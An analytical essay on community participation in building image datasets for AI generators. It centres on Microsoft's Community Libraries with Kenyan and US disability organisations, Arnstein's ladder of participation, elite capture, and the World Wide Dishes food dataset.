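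There are good reasons to let a lead speak for the community. A judgement reached after months of discussion may well be better than the average of quick opinions from people who have never discussed the matter. A lead is also answerable to members in a way that an anonymous online worker is not. When members who donated photographs asked the US lead who would choose the words to describe them, she could tell them that she would, on behalf of the community. Bypassing an organisation's spokesperson can also be dangerous. Townsend and Lupin note that governments have long silenced groups, including Indigenous peoples under colonial rule, by refusing to recognise their representatives.

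Still, the decision fits Coyne's argument less well than the citation suggests. Coyne finds it implausible that a lone annotator has authority just by being an annotator. Coyne's proposed route to authority requires both a random or representative selection of annotators and the developers' consent to be bound by them. The leads were volunteers for the project from within each organisation, so their authority would have to come from another source. Coyne does include consent and democratic representation among the possible sources. But for questions such as whether a tone is culturally appropriate, which seems close to what the leads were rating, Coyne usually recommends the evidence model.

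Townsend and Lupin distinguish between having inside knowledge of a group, speaking as one of its members, and speaking for it in a way that commits it. These distinctions help to show where a lead's authority is strong and where it is weak. On the main philosophical account, someone speaks for a group only if the group intends to make the statement and authorises them to make it, and they are aware of both. For the broad themes, the leads come reasonably close to meeting these conditions, because they knew their role, their organisations had signed contracts, and some members had discussed the themes.

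A single rating can be expert evidence without expressing a group's intention. The lead of the Kenyan short-stature organisation criticised a picture of a person on a stepping stool because the stool lacked a second step, so anyone using it could easily fall. She was surely right, but it is very unlikely that her organisation had formed an intention about stools.

It therefore seems better to treat a lead's judgment as authoritative on the themes and as expert evidence on individual pictures. Coyne thinks authority and evidence combine more coherently than the other pairs, and cites a comparison with juries, whose verdicts deserve respect both because of how a court selects jurors and because the verdicts tend to be right.

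The lead of the Kenyan blindness organisation would give a high score to a respectful classroom scene in which a student has both hands on a braille device, even if the device was drawn imperfectly. Developers who treated his score as final would have to accept it, while those who treated it as evidence could accept his view of the scene and still record that the device is wrong. They could also ask for a second opinion without insulting him. The study reports no ratings of these pictures by any other member, so it does not show how closely members would agree with their leads.

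### Elite capture

In *The Problem of Speaking for Others*, Alcoff (1991) asks whether it is ever valid to speak for people less privileged than oneself. The philosopher Táíwò explains in *Being-in-the-Room Privilege* why even a well-meant consultation can go wrong. He uses the term "elite capture" to describe how a group's most advantaged people control its political agenda and resources. Education, money and immigration rules determine who gets into the rooms where people make decisions, so the members of a marginalised group who get in are likely to differ from the rest in exactly the respects that matter. Táíwò, a Black professor, describes a journalist who offered to hand a story over to him because she did not know what it was like to be Black, although the story was about a kind of poor neighbourhood where neither of them had grown up.

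The disability project also limited who could take part. The researchers found the organisations through contacts within Microsoft and an international NGO, and each lead had to give three days a week for three months. The people at the Nairobi workshop had formal jobs, and they worried, among other things, about how pictures of poorer, rural members would reflect on the group. This looks like a mild case of elite capture, although nobody seems to have acted in bad faith.

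Táíwò still accepts that some people may represent others, and that deferring to the person in the room is often an improvement on what came before. He recommends being accountable to people outside the room and building new rooms that include them. In Flint, Michigan, for example, residents with lead in their tap water worked with scientists to test it and discredit the official figures. The Kenyan lead's rural visits were a modest step of the same kind. Thieme and colleagues add that the leads spoke the local languages and knew who in their communities was hard to reach, which outside researchers would not have known.

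This is a good defence of what happened in Kenya but a weaker one of the method, because the rural visits depended heavily on the lead's judgement, and a less conscientious lead might have stopped after the workshop. Thieme and colleagues describe no comparable search for the groups missing from the US consultation, though ordinary members there donated photographs.

People with no organisation to speak for them are worse off still, and developers may be tempted to invent one. Townsend and Lupin describe consultations in Uganda for a United Nations forest programme. NGOs divided the local population into "communities" of smallholder farmers, bricklayers, charcoal dealers and timber traders, and invited "representatives" of each who had no mandate. A company could do the same with image data and then say that the community had decided. Coyne warns of "responsibility laundering", in which developers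 advertise other people's authority while keeping most of the control, so that they appear less to blame for any harm.

### Dissent and change

A single score cannot record disagreement among community members. If the lead gives a picture 2 out of 5, a model trained on that score cannot learn that many members would have given it 4. A panel does not necessarily solve this problem. Participants in Johnson and colleagues' study could not agree whether a picture of a guide cane with red reflective tape was appropriate, so the researchers left tape out of the checklist. They also dropped other highly contested criteria, and they acknowledge that this risks reproducing the dominant view.

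Defenders of the single lead can answer that members had their chance to dissent earlier, when the organisation was negotiating its themes, but this does not help members who missed the negotiation. The argument over rural pictures at least ended in a decision, whereas the result does not show the argument over red tape. It would take fairly little effort to have several members rate a shared sample of pictures and to publish the spread of their scores. Where the aim is to learn what a divided community prefers, Coyne similarly recommends keeping the percentage who said yes rather than reducing it to a single verdict.

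Essentialism, the belief that a group has a fixed nature which all its members share, is also a danger. The bounded community offers some protection, since two organisations of people with dwarfism can publish quite different pictures of life with dwarfism. Each picture can still become outdated. The US lead talked about "separation staring", when people of average height gawk at someone with dwarfism. The researchers asked whether AI could instead portray a future in which people with dwarfism are better integrated. She was open to the idea, but said she would feel validated if some images still showed the staring, because it is part of her community's history and has not stopped. Another member might disagree, and she might change her mind if the staring became rare.

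Judgements of individual pictures can change much sooner. Six months after the first round, the lead of the Kenyan blindness organisation rated some of the same pictures again. His agreement with his earlier ratings was moderate, with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.54. On this measure, 1 is perfect agreement and a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement. Most of the changes were small. In several of the examples, he lowered the score because he noticed a blindfold or an implausible guide dog that he had missed before. The study interprets the changes as refinement of his judgement, not random noise. If that is right, a model trained on the first round has learned from ratings that missed details he would now notice.

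Thieme and colleagues accept that a community's idea of good representation changes over time, and the leads intend to keep building on their collections. An organisation could put a date on its library and have members review the pictures and ratings every few years. These reviews would need further funding, because the contracts in this project covered three to four months.

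## Agency: supplying images versus making decisions

Agency is the power to make or block decisions about how others depict one's group. Supplying pictures or opinions does not amount to agency, however many people do it. For example, a charity can give a developer 400 photographs and still have no influence over how the developer's model depicts the charity's members.

### The decisions at stake

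For a dataset of images, six decisions matter: what counts as good depiction, which categories organise the pictures, which pictures go in, what words describe them, who may use the result, and whether the project goes ahead at all. In the project that produced the Community Libraries, three disability organisations and a research team at Microsoft shared these decisions. Going by the account of Thieme and colleagues, the division was roughly this:

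| Decision | The organisations' part | Microsoft's part |
|---|---|---|
| Good depiction | Settled the themes after consulting members | Asked for good examples only, and removed offensive AI pictures before the leads rated them |
| Categories | Named and filled the themes and sub-themes | Suggested five themes with four sub-themes each |
| Images | Chose the photographs and the rules for showing groups and children | Set the target of 400 |
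| Descriptions | Gave the reasons for each choice and picked the terms for their members | Set the question, and used GPT-4o to turn the answers into prompts |
| Use | Signed the contract | Asked, in the contract, for open release of the dataset |
| Going ahead | Agreed to take part | Chose which disabilities to work on |

The organisations had the most power over the photographs and the words. This was a change for the US lead, who said near the end of the project, "We are very used to things being decided for us". Microsoft's structures were also flexible enough for her organisation to use three main themes instead of five. Thieme and colleagues accept that the structures still steered how each community defined good representation.

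The organisations had much less power over how the project began and what would come of it. Microsoft chose dwarfism and vision impairment because two disability experts had reviewed AI pictures for 662 prompts across ten kinds of disability and found more defects for these two. This was sensible, but it gave organisations for the other disabilities no say. Controlling a library also gave an organisation no control over any image generator, since Thieme and colleagues leave open how best to use the libraries to improve one.

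Another library made with the same Microsoft tool is harder to classify. According to Branding in Asia's *Community-Built Image Libraries to Improve AI Representation*, an international group of people who use prostheses made by Ottobock defined what good depiction means, then selected and described the content. Some of it came from users around the world and some from Ottobock's image libraries, which the company presumably built partly to sell its products. Selecting from someone else's archive can still be a real decision, as long as the people selecting may reject all of it and add what is missing.

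### Consultation, paid annotation and individual consent

Consultation and agency differ in what happens when participants say no. In a consultation, the organiser may listen and then proceed anyway. Most participation in AI seems to be consultation. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, a review by Delgado and colleagues cited by Thieme and colleagues, found that most projects only consult people, asking them to state their preferences once or to help with a user interface.

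Paid annotation gives people more work but doesn't necessarily let them make more decisions. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), a study based on 24 interviews and several weeks at two annotation companies, describes how clients begin the work by turning their own needs into instructions. A partially sighted annotator could spend a week marking white canes in photographs without any chance to say that braille devices matter more. Applying labels is also only one part of the job. *Reimagining Data Work* (2026), which reports on a series of annotation workshops, lists others, including defining the labels, choosing the data, resolving disagreements and shaping later uses.

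Diebold and Tan (2026) use this difference to define when annotation is participatory. According to *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers*, they hold that annotators must have authority over how the problem is framed, for example over the categories. Rating pictures on several dimensions chosen by researchers would not qualify. Partly for this reason, the Microsoft team asked each community lead for a single overall score. The lead could then decide what mattered in a picture, although the team still chose the scale and the image generators.

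Contributors can be paid and still make decisions. In *Can Data Work be Reparative?*, Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor (2026) followed Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian organisation that builds text datasets about online abuse with people who have experienced it or work against it. Tattle regards these contributors as experts and wants to pay them accordingly. It brought 23 of them together for six workshops to develop 2,000 prompts for testing how safely chatbots respond in Hindi. Tattle had picked hate as the first subject, and the group chose sex-related crimes as the second. Both were on a list of 12 hazards in a benchmark by ML Commons, the industry and academic consortium that funded the project. The contributors therefore had a real choice, but within a framework that somebody else had built, which is probably common when the money comes from outside.

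Individual consent protects a person's control over her own picture. Agreeing to appear in a dataset does not give a blind schoolgirl a say in how it represents blind students. But if she refuses to let her picture be used, her organisation's approval should not override that.

Contributors can also lack decision-making power even when the people in charge share their identity. *Towards participatory speech dataset curation* (Sheppard, Ovalle and colleagues, 2026) discusses StammerTalk, a dataset of stuttered speech started by AI researchers who stutter. Community members successfully argued for its public release, but the core team had designed the project without the speakers. Both the speakers and the researchers reported feeling empowered in a later survey, so that feeling is weak evidence about who made the decisions. Community members had more say in the design of World Wide Dishes,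 a dataset of food pictures and descriptions. According to *The Human Labour of Data Work* (2025), they guided the research process as well as contributing data.

### Arnstein's ladder of participation

These distinctions are older than AI. Sherry Arnstein had been the chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities, a US federal programme of the 1960s for poor urban neighbourhoods. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969) equated participation with power and ranked eight kinds of participation by how far citizens could determine the outcome.

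The two lowest rungs, manipulation and therapy, are not participation. In manipulation, officials put people on committees to win their support. In therapy, officials treat the participants as the problem. Arnstein's example is a father whose baby died after a hospital doctor sent the baby home with advice to feed it sugar water. When the father complained, a local agency invited him to child-care sessions. A developer would do something similar, though far less grave, by answering a complaint about demeaning pictures with a lesson on writing better prompts.

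Arnstein called the next three rungs tokenism. People can hear and speak, but they have no means of making anyone act on what they say. They are:

- Informing, where information flows only from officials to citizens. A company that publishes an explanation of its data filters is at this level.
- Consultation, where officials ask for opinions, as in a survey about generated pictures, without any assurance of using them.
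- Placation, where a few hand-picked people get seats on a board and may advise, while others keep the right to decide.

Citizens begin to have power in a partnership, in which both sides negotiate and neither can change the rules alone. With delegated power, they hold most of the votes or a veto over a particular programme, and with citizen control, they govern it.

New Haven, Connecticut, illustrates the range. Officials there called a meeting of 300 residents about a funding proposal they had already written, and asked for a show of hands on items such as a health clinic. An observer compared this to asking who favours motherhood. Residents of the Hill neighbourhood later formed their own corporation, which received $110,000 of the city's $117,000 planning grant to hire its own staff and consultants, and held 11 of the 21 seats on the board. The money mattered as well as the votes, because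 it meant residents no longer had to rely on the city's experts to tell them what was possible. A community organisation that could hire its own machine-learning engineer would have a similar advantage.

Arnstein also showed how consultation can produce misleading answers. Surveys repeatedly found that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds. Most of the mothers did not know what else was on offer, and assumed that a small request was more likely to be granted. Arnstein thought they might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that free health insurance was possible. Similarly, an organisation that a developer asks for photographs might prefer to change the automatic filters that discard such photographs, if it knew about them.

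Arnstein said the ladder is a simplification, since neither citizens nor officials are a uniform group and real programmes might need 150 rungs. It also ranks a whole programme, although power can differ between decisions. The Kenyan blindness organisation had something like delegated power over its photographs and a partnership over its categories, but no part in deciding which disabilities Microsoft would study. Averaging these would tell us little, so it is better to place each decision on the ladder separately.

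Recent criticism of participatory AI largely repeats Arnstein's complaint about tokenism. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues cite scholars who find that participatory AI has done little to cede power and that companies can co-opt it. Sheppard and colleagues use the term "participation washing" for temporary involvement that should be a lasting commitment. A three-month project could be criticised in the same way, even if its participants made real decisions.

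### Agency held by a collective

The citizens Arnstein described acted through boards and corporations. In *Collective Agency in Art-making*, Safir, Tahsin and colleagues (2025) looked for agency in the less formal setting of a shared art practice. Over nine months in 2024, they held workshops with 26 art and architecture students, architects and designers in Bangladesh, and group discussions with five rickshaw painters. They also interviewed 14 artists who draw henna designs on skin or paint alpana, traditional Bengali patterns, on floors and streets.

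They define collective agency as the capacity of a group to work together towards shared goals, often against existing power structures. In these arts they found three sources of it:

- Resonance means that the work draws on a culture the artist shares with others. One henna artist adapts Indian designs, which often include goddesses, for her many Muslim clients. Architecture students complained that AI tools gave them trees with foreign-looking leaves.
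- Co-creation means that several people make the work. When an artist paints alpana on a street, neighbours join in and volunteers redirect the traffic.
- Recognition means that the artist's own community decides whose work has value. Among rickshaw painters, a pupil's mentor judges when the pupil is ready, and a senior painter said that it takes at least 20 years to become good.

If many people make and hand down a design, no one person seems entitled to license it. Safir and colleagues therefore propose that developers obtain collective consent before adding traditional works to a dataset, and that artists be able to bargain collectively.

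The study makes a good case that these arts are collective, but it is less clear who could exercise the agency. Neighbours who paint a street together on a holiday cannot easily sign a contract with a technology company, and someone would need the authority to consent or refuse on behalf of rickshaw painters in general. It is also unclear who belongs to the group. The henna artist who adapts Indian designs also follows artists in Africa and the Middle East on Instagram for ideas. Some participants thought in individual terms. A junior rickshaw painter objected to people uploading "my artwork" to AI tools, called it stealing, and said that anyone who wanted original work should commission it.

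Collective and individual agency will therefore sometimes conflict, for example if most painters refuse an offer that one of them wants to accept. Sheppard and colleagues recommend deciding early which choices need group consensus and which belong to each person. A reasonable division would let the group decide about shared motifs, categories and terms, and each person decide about her own photographs and original works.

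### The argument for community decision

The case for giving communities these decisions can be set out in four steps:

1. The way people depict a group affects how others treat its members.
2. No neutral fact settles how to depict the group.
3. The group's members have knowledge and standing that outsiders lack.
4. So the members should decide.

The first three statements do not strictly imply the fourth. The argument also needs a connecting principle, roughly that when the facts don't settle a choice, the people who understand the matter and have to live with the result should make it.

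Thieme and colleagues support the first premise with research that links media portrayals of disability to public attitudes, access to education and jobs, and how disabled people see themselves. This research concerns the media in general, and a single generated picture will hardly change how an employer behaves. But a popular generator supplies similar pictures to very many people, so small effects could add up, though we can only guess how large the total is. If the premise were false, a group could still object to insulting pictures as wrong in themselves, but it would have a weaker claim on a developer's money and time and less reason to spend its own.

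The second premise is too strong, because some pictures of a community are inaccurate. If a community flatters itself by showing only its doctors and athletes, an outsider can point out what is missing, because there are facts about who else belongs to it.

In practice, the leads' choices were more mixed than this worry suggests. The US lead had a photograph of entertainers with dwarfism on a stage, which could have suggested that others were exploiting them. She cropped it differently to include the audience, who were members of her own community. This served the organisation's image, but it also gave the viewer more information about the event. The urban Kenyans who feared pictures of rural life better illustrate the danger, and contact with other members, rather than a developer's veto, corrected them.

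Developers also have a reputation to protect, so taking the decision away from the group does not remove self-interest. The second premise still holds, but only for the choice among accurate pictures. If facts settled that choice too, the people who knew the facts best should decide, and group members would contribute as expert witnesses.

The third premise combines two claims that support different conclusions. Decent evidence supports the claim about knowledge. Thieme and colleagues cite a study by Hall and colleagues in which annotators from outside a region tended to favour exaggerated, stereotypical pictures of it over realistic ones. Arnstein gives a similar example from Denver, where planners assumed that poor residents needed lessons in shopping because local shopkeepers overcharged them. The residents explained that the same shopkeepers gave them credit and cashed their welfare cheques,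 and the two sides agreed to create credit institutions instead.

But the Denver planners learned this by consulting people. Because members can pass on what they know, their knowledge alone supports a duty to ask them and take their answers seriously, but it does not show that they should have the final word. Their knowledge also has gaps, as the Kenyan lead found when he met blind farmers.

Members' claim to decide must therefore rest mainly on their standing as the people who bear the consequences of a bad picture, whereas a developer can move on to the next product. If the claim about standing failed, a developer would still owe members a proper consultation and an explanation whenever it didn't follow their advice. If only the claim about knowledge failed, members could still make the decision and call in outside experts, as the residents of New Haven did.

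### Users, artists and the law

People outside the community also have a legitimate interest in what a model can depict. A novelist may want a picture of a lonely blind man, and a teacher may want one that shows how strangers stare at people with dwarfism. A community that could forbid such pictures would be controlling other people's speech, which is a good reason to limit what it decides. It can reasonably control its own dataset, and it has a strong claim over what a model shows when the prompt doesn't specify. Its claim is weaker when a user asks for something specific and lawful. Mack and colleagues (2026) tested a compromise in which interfaces show users disabled people's ideals and prompt them to reconsider, but still let them choose the image.

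Artists and photographers have a separate claim, because a community's right to choose pictures of itself does not include a right to use those pictures without their makers' permission. A bride may be happy for a dataset to include a photograph of her hands while the henna artist objects to the use of the design. It seems best to require both to agree, even though this will sometimes exclude a good picture.

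A community can have real authority even if the developer can sometimes overrule it. Developers can object that they cannot bind themselves to somebody else's decisions because they may have to answer in court for what their models produce, and the law may well require them to keep a veto over some content. Coyne compares annotators who have authority with the independent agencies that governments create and then leave to make their own decisions. Model Cities is a closer parallel, because federal law gave each city council the final say over the plans, but residents in several cities still held a majority on the planning board. A developer could similarly list in advance the grounds on which it would overrule a community, and give its reasons each time it did.

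In the disability project, the researchers exercised a mild veto without such an arrangement. They removed clearly offensive AI pictures, such as ones that made adults with dwarfism look like infants, before the leads saw them. They had a good reason, which was to spare the leads distress, but some leads might have preferred to see and condemn the pictures. Thieme and colleagues now suggest considering how much choice people have about engaging with negative material.

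With these limits, the argument supports giving a community the decision over its own dataset and terms, a strong say over a model's defaults, and no general power over what users request. It does not show how a community could obtain any of this. Small communities would gain the most, since they would lose any vote among all users, but they have little to bargain with. In Philadelphia, residents won five of the eleven seats on a planning committee after threatening to protest against the city's application for federal money. Arnstein counted about 15 cities, out of the first 75 in the programme, that shared significant power, and all but one did so because citizens angrily demanded it. A developer with a billion pictures loses almost nothing if an organisation of 600 people withholds its 400. The organisation's refusal would have little effect without a law, a favourable contract or an alliance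 with many similar organisations.

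## Building a dataset: how communities choose and describe their images

Filling a Community Library with 400 photographs took the leads of the three disability organisations in the Microsoft project three days a week for three months, even though the organisations have hundreds or thousands of members. Thieme and colleagues built the software, the Community Library Creator, while the leads were using it. Only the first activity existed at the start, and the team designed the rest week by week in response to what the leads did.

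### From ten photographs to five themes

When the researchers first asked colleagues what their communities valued, people named abstract values such as independence or diversity but could not say what either would look like in a picture. The leads therefore started with pictures. Each lead put at least ten photographs on a digital pinboard and answered three questions about every one: why they had selected it, what made it a good representation, and what they wanted other people to understand from it.

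Many of the answers responded to stereotypes. The lead of the Kenyan short-stature organisation chose a photograph of three footballers mid-game. She explained that people associate football with height and speed, and that the picture shows athletes need passion more than a particular body size. The lead of the Kenyan blindness organisation struggled to find any picture online that did not rely on stereotypes. The typical result was a white man with sunglasses, a cane and a guide dog.

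Each lead then made a mock magazine, choosing a cover picture and a title and filling five feature pages, each with one main picture and three supporting ones. The leads could add pages, but all found five enough. The limit made them decide which themes mattered most, and the supporting pictures made them think about variety within a theme. The researchers wanted this because nobody can test a model against a vague idea of good depiction.

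At this stage the Kenyan blindness organisation kept education, assistive technology and social inclusion as themes. It replaced empowerment and independence with professional contributions to the economy and to sport, which are also easier to photograph.

Each lead then took the themes to members. The leads had to explain how image generators work, so the researchers supplied slides, webinars and a growing list of answers to common questions. Members wanted to know whether someone could use the pictures for bullying, and whether their faces would be recognisable in generated images. They also added requirements. Members of both Kenyan organisations wanted to counter the belief that disabled people are unable to raise a family or have no right to do so. Those with vision impairments asked for realistic eyes, neither distorted nor enlarged.

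### One photograph, from the shelf to the prompt

One photograph in the Kenyan blindness organisation's library shows a blind woman arranging goods in her shop with a sighted assistant. A picture like this clearly fit once professional contributions had become a theme. The researchers had kept the total at 400 pictures to limit the organisations' work, which allowed about 20 for each sub-theme in the suggested structure of five themes with four sub-themes each.

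The lead described the picture in three steps. First, he wrote why he had chosen it. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then used his answer and the photograph to draft a prompt, which he could edit. Finally, he drew and labelled up to five boxes around people, animals or objects that mattered to his community.

| Step | Who did it | What it recorded about the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | The lead | The picture shows independence, creativity and entrepreneurship. The owner works "in collaboration with" her assistant, arranges the shelves by a system she can remember, and manages with minimal support. |
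| Prompt | GPT-4o, with the lead's review | A shop owner with total sight loss arranges products "with the help of" a sighted assistant, which shows her entrepreneurship and organisational skills. |
| Boxes | The lead | A middle-aged blind woman holding two beauty products, a sighted assistant helping to arrange the goods, and tagged products in systematic order. |

An ordinary caption might say that two people are stocking shelves. In his answer, the lead explains that the order on the shelves matters because it lets the owner keep track of her goods. The prompt leaves out independence and memory, and it describes the woman as getting help from an assistant rather than collaborating with one. The lead may have seen nothing wrong with the new wording, but it is a real change in a picture he chose partly to show independence. The boxes add a detail that his reason left out, which is that the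 products have tags. These presumably let the owner identify each product by touch.

The researchers then combined the prompt, the box labels and a note that the scene is in Kenya, and gave the combined text to image generators. According to *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers*, they used 100 prompts from the library, including the shop prompt, and sent each to three generators. The lead rated the images on the five-point scale. He saw only the short prompt next to each picture, because the researchers wanted his opinion of the depiction, not a check on whether every tag had appeared.

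The leads judged more than accuracy. The lead of the short-stature organisation liked the body proportions in a generated picture of a sports competitor with a trophy and medal, but she gave it 4 instead of 5 because the person's casual T-shirt didn't look like sports kit. The lead of the blindness organisation gave top marks to a picture of a computer class, but he suggested adding a learner with low vision and no earphones to show viewers that the students had different levels of sight.

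### Where the plan did not fit

The researchers wanted themes of equal size for a technical reason. If half of a library showed classrooms, a model trained on it might put blind people in classrooms too often. Equal groups also make it easier to compare how well a model does on each theme.

Themes differ in how many pictures they need. Graduation ceremonies look much alike, so a few photographs can cover them, while work includes formal, informal and creative jobs in many kinds of place. Twenty pictures of each would be more than graduations need and too few for work. The four sub-themes in each of the US organisation's three themes held between 23 and 46 pictures. When a sub-theme attracted more pictures than planned, the leads split it or added another.

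The Kenyan blindness organisation, by contrast, had too few images for some topics. It found only 7 for the digital economy and 13 for competitions or tournaments, and the researchers did not insist on a minimum. The lead added farming in about the ninth week, after his rural visits, and said it was the only change of this kind he had to make.

How an organisation collected its pictures also affected what they showed. All three organisations asked members for photographs and took new ones, and the two dwarfism organisations also searched their archives. Members mostly donated portraits of individuals, whereas the Kenyan lead's visits produced more pictures of groups. An organisation that relied entirely on donations could easily end up with a library that mostly shows its members alone. Groups were also harder to include because the organisations had to work out whose consent they needed.

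The leads had trouble with the boxes at first because they did not know which objects would be relevant to an AI model. They labelled general things such as a wall clock, and did so inconsistently. The team then restricted the boxes to people, animals and objects that mattered to the community, with a maximum of five per picture. This helped, but gaps remained. A footstool was labelled in some pictures and not in others, and the label for one white cane left out that it was folded. The US lead avoided some of these gaps by writing herself a template for recording each person's age, gender, culture or race, type of dwarfism, and what they were doing. Such gaps matter more in a set of 400 pictures than in a set of a billion, because the smaller set has few other examples to make up for them.

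All three organisations rated their library 4 out of 5 for how well it represented their community. They had built these collections themselves, so the good scores are not surprising. Even so, the Kenyan short-stature organisation wanted better image quality and more children and elderly people, and the blindness organisation wanted more families and groups. The leads found it slow and mentally tiring to keep reconciling what they wanted to show with the demand for balance, but the structure helped them track their progress and know when they had finished. It would probably be better to keep a target for the total and let the size of each theme depend on how varied that part of life is.

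### Life as it is, or as people hope it will be

A library contains real photographs, so a community can choose which parts of the present to show, and how often, but it cannot show the future. The Kenyan blindness organisation's magazine included a blind DJ and a photographer with a vision impairment. Both jobs are presumably rare among blind Kenyans, and there may be only seven pictures for the digital economy because there are few people to photograph.

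Kilimanjaro Blind Trust Africa wants to show blind people as well-dressed businesspeople and active farmers and athletes, instead of beggars on street corners, according to Nicholas Kalovwe, a project officer there, in Microsoft's May 2026 feature *Why better AI starts with the people it often misses*. There is a good case for this choice, because the public has seen plenty of pictures that invite pity, and parents who have never seen a blind photographer may not think of photography as a possible career for their blind daughter. But some blind Kenyans presumably do beg, and an image library without them leaves out the people who have the least.

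The US lead wanted some AI pictures to keep showing the staring that people with dwarfism still face, because she imagined someone from her own community searching for pictures and finding some that were true to life. One could "paint rainbows and unicorns and sunshine", she said, but people with dwarfism also take pride in where their community has come from.

Images of a world that better integrates people with dwarfism might encourage strangers to be more inclusive. They might also persuade strangers that the problem has gone away and that nobody needs a footstool any more. People with dwarfism still get stared at, so a generator that never produced a staring bystander would leave out a familiar part of their lives.

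An ordinary café scene does not need a stranger staring from the next table by default, but a teacher might request one for a picture about prejudice. The model can only draw him well if it has been trained on examples, so an organisation could include a few photographs of staring and explain in the written reason what they show. The method makes this slightly awkward because the researchers asked throughout for good representation. A lead who can give only one score may not know whether an accurate picture of bad behaviour should get a 5 or a 1.

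The beggars raise a different problem, about proportions. Hope seems a good reason to show blind photographers more often than one would meet them in Nairobi, but a much weaker reason to remove anybody altogether.

### Later libraries

A few more groups have since used the method. Microsoft's *A new approach to AI data puts communities in charge* includes photographs from libraries by Ottobock, the prosthetics manufacturer, and by an organisation called Black Albinism. Black people with albinism might, for example, want to point out the hats they wear against the sun, or how close they sit to their work because of poor eyesight. An outsider could see both in a photograph without realising they were related to albinism.

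Ottobock started collecting images in May 2026. People with limb differences select and describe the pictures. They want to show parenting, cooking and other ordinary activities, since most existing pictures of amputees come from medicine or sport. Martin Böhm, an Ottobock executive, told Microsoft that AI "has never seen the real life of amputees". He also said that the community keeps editorial authority and that the company plans to publish the finished library for anyone working with AI.

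Together with the original three, this makes five known libraries, finished or under way. Microsoft says the tool is still in controlled use with specific organisations while its team works on the engineering, safety and legal controls needed for a wider release. The Community Scorers study of November 2026 tested only the original three communities. It is therefore unclear whether an organisation could manage the process without researchers on hand every week, which Thieme and colleagues also list as a question for future work.

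### World Wide Dishes

A community can also collect pictures without a company's backing or a membership list. *The World Wide Recipe* (Magomere, Ishida and colleagues, 2024) describes World Wide Dishes, a collection of local foods and their associated customs. Its 12 organisers, most of them from African countries, set up a website where any adult could enter dishes from their own culture. They designed it to work on a slow mobile connection, and about 62% of contributors used a phone. They also added a leaderboard of countries to encourage people to contribute. They collected entries in April and May 2024.

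Contributors gave a dish's name in their own language, its region and ingredients, the time of day when people eat it, and any utensils, drinks or special occasions associated with it. They could add a photograph if they had one. The organisers treated contributors as experts on their own cultures and did not decide where a dish came from, because trade, migration and shifting borders have spread many dishes across several countries. There was no equivalent of a community lead, and if people in two countries claimed the same dish but prepared it differently, both entries could stand. This is easier with food than with a group's public image, because a Nigerian contributor's description of a rice dish does little harm to people in Ghana who describe it differently.

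Magomere and colleagues' dataset contains 765 dishes from 106 countries, with names in 131 languages. World Cuisines, a comparable dataset drawn from Wikipedia and related sites, is about three times as large, but the researchers could not find 462 of their dishes in it. They searched by name, so they may have missed some variant spellings.

World Cuisines, the web-based collection, has ten entries for Italian stuffed pasta but only one for "pottage", which is linked to many countries and illustrated with a potato pottage with truffle. In Nigeria, pottage is a category, like soup, and Nigerian contributors to World Wide Dishes listed three separate kinds: adalu, úkwà and akìdì.

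The organisers intended the collection for testing models. They used the names to generate pictures of dishes from the United States and five African countries, and asked people from each country to review them. With OpenAI's DALL-E 3, the newest of the three models they tested, reviewers recognised the correct food in 83% of the pictures for the United States, 54% for South Africa and 15% for Cameroon. African dishes often appeared in rough clay bowls, regardless of how people serve them. These models are old, so the percentages are weak evidence of how current ones perform, but researchers can still use the names and customs to test newer models.

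World Wide Dishes also has gaps. Most contributions came from Africa, the form was in English, and the organisers recruited largely through people they knew. Magomere and colleagues accept this skew because they were looking for food that is scarce online. The share of the world's cooking that the collection covers is unknown.

### The people in between

World Wide Dishes depended on volunteers called community ambassadors, who connected the organisers with contributors. Several of the organisers were ambassadors themselves. *The Human Labour of Data Work*, which draws on the team's field notes and later reflections, found that social media posts brought in few dishes, even when the ambassadors wrote them. The ambassadors therefore approached people one at a time. One had organised free classes in the community for more than six years and thought that this was why people felt safe taking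 part.

The ambassadors ran WhatsApp groups in local languages, translated answers and sometimes filled in the form for people who had trouble with it. During testing, they told the organisers that people could read the consent form but not understand it, so ambassadors and organisers wrote a shorter one together. The ambassadors also noticed gaps in the collection. One realised that it had too little food from the Hausa, one of Nigeria's three largest ethnic groups, and asked a Hausa acquaintance to spread the word. The lead who added blind farmers to his library filled a similar gap. In both projects, finding out who was missing depended on someone who knew the community well.

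Contributors often had to do their own research. Some realised they did not know how to make the dishes they had grown up with, and could find little about them online, so they phoned their mothers, sisters and grandmothers. An Egyptian ambassador renewed the appeal during Ramadan and made a point of photographing the meals the family ate to break its fast each evening.

Many contributors uploaded pictures from the web, and the organisers had to delete any whose licence they could not establish. They held regular office hours to explain the rules, but the collection was still smaller and less representative than they had wanted. The licensing rule was necessary for a dataset that anyone may use, but it was hardest on people who had no photographs of their own.

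### Work, pay and benefit

Contributors to World Wide Dishes received no money. The organisers say they wanted to pay, but services such as PayPal and Wise were unavailable in many of the places concerned, and many people had no digital bank account. Some ambassadors approached fewer people because they felt they were asking friends and relatives to work for nothing. The organisers intend to pay contributors if the project grows.

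*The Human Labour of Data Work* describes a catch-22 in which such communities either take on burdensome work or continue to be left out by models. Ambassadors sometimes found themselves using this to recruit contributors, arguing that models draw their community's food badly and that members should supply accurate data to teach them. This promised more than the project could deliver, because a test can show that a model draws adalu badly but does not teach it to draw adalu well. The study calls it misleading to tell communities that taking part will secure their place in future media. It also suggests that many contributors may have acted from a sense of mutual obligation, which the companies that build the models are unlikely to share.

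Reviewers also described nearly a third of the generated pictures of Nigerian food as disturbing. The organisers added warnings and offered support only after some reviewers had reported distress. The Microsoft team screened offensive pictures to try to spare the leads this distress.

Microsoft's contracts also paid each organisation for its time. Three days a week for 13 weeks is 39 working days, or about ten photographs a day. Those days also covered webinars, interviews, meetings with members and rating generated pictures, but not any of the time that members gave. Even with payment, one of the three communities did not supply the full set of 300 ratings.

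Besides being paid, the leads enjoyed working with their members, especially on workshops and field trips, and were proud of the collections. The US lead called it "truly a life changing opportunity" to have a say that came directly from her community. These benefits do not depend on whether image generators improve, but they went mainly to the people who made the decisions. A member who sent in a photograph and heard nothing more would have gained much less.

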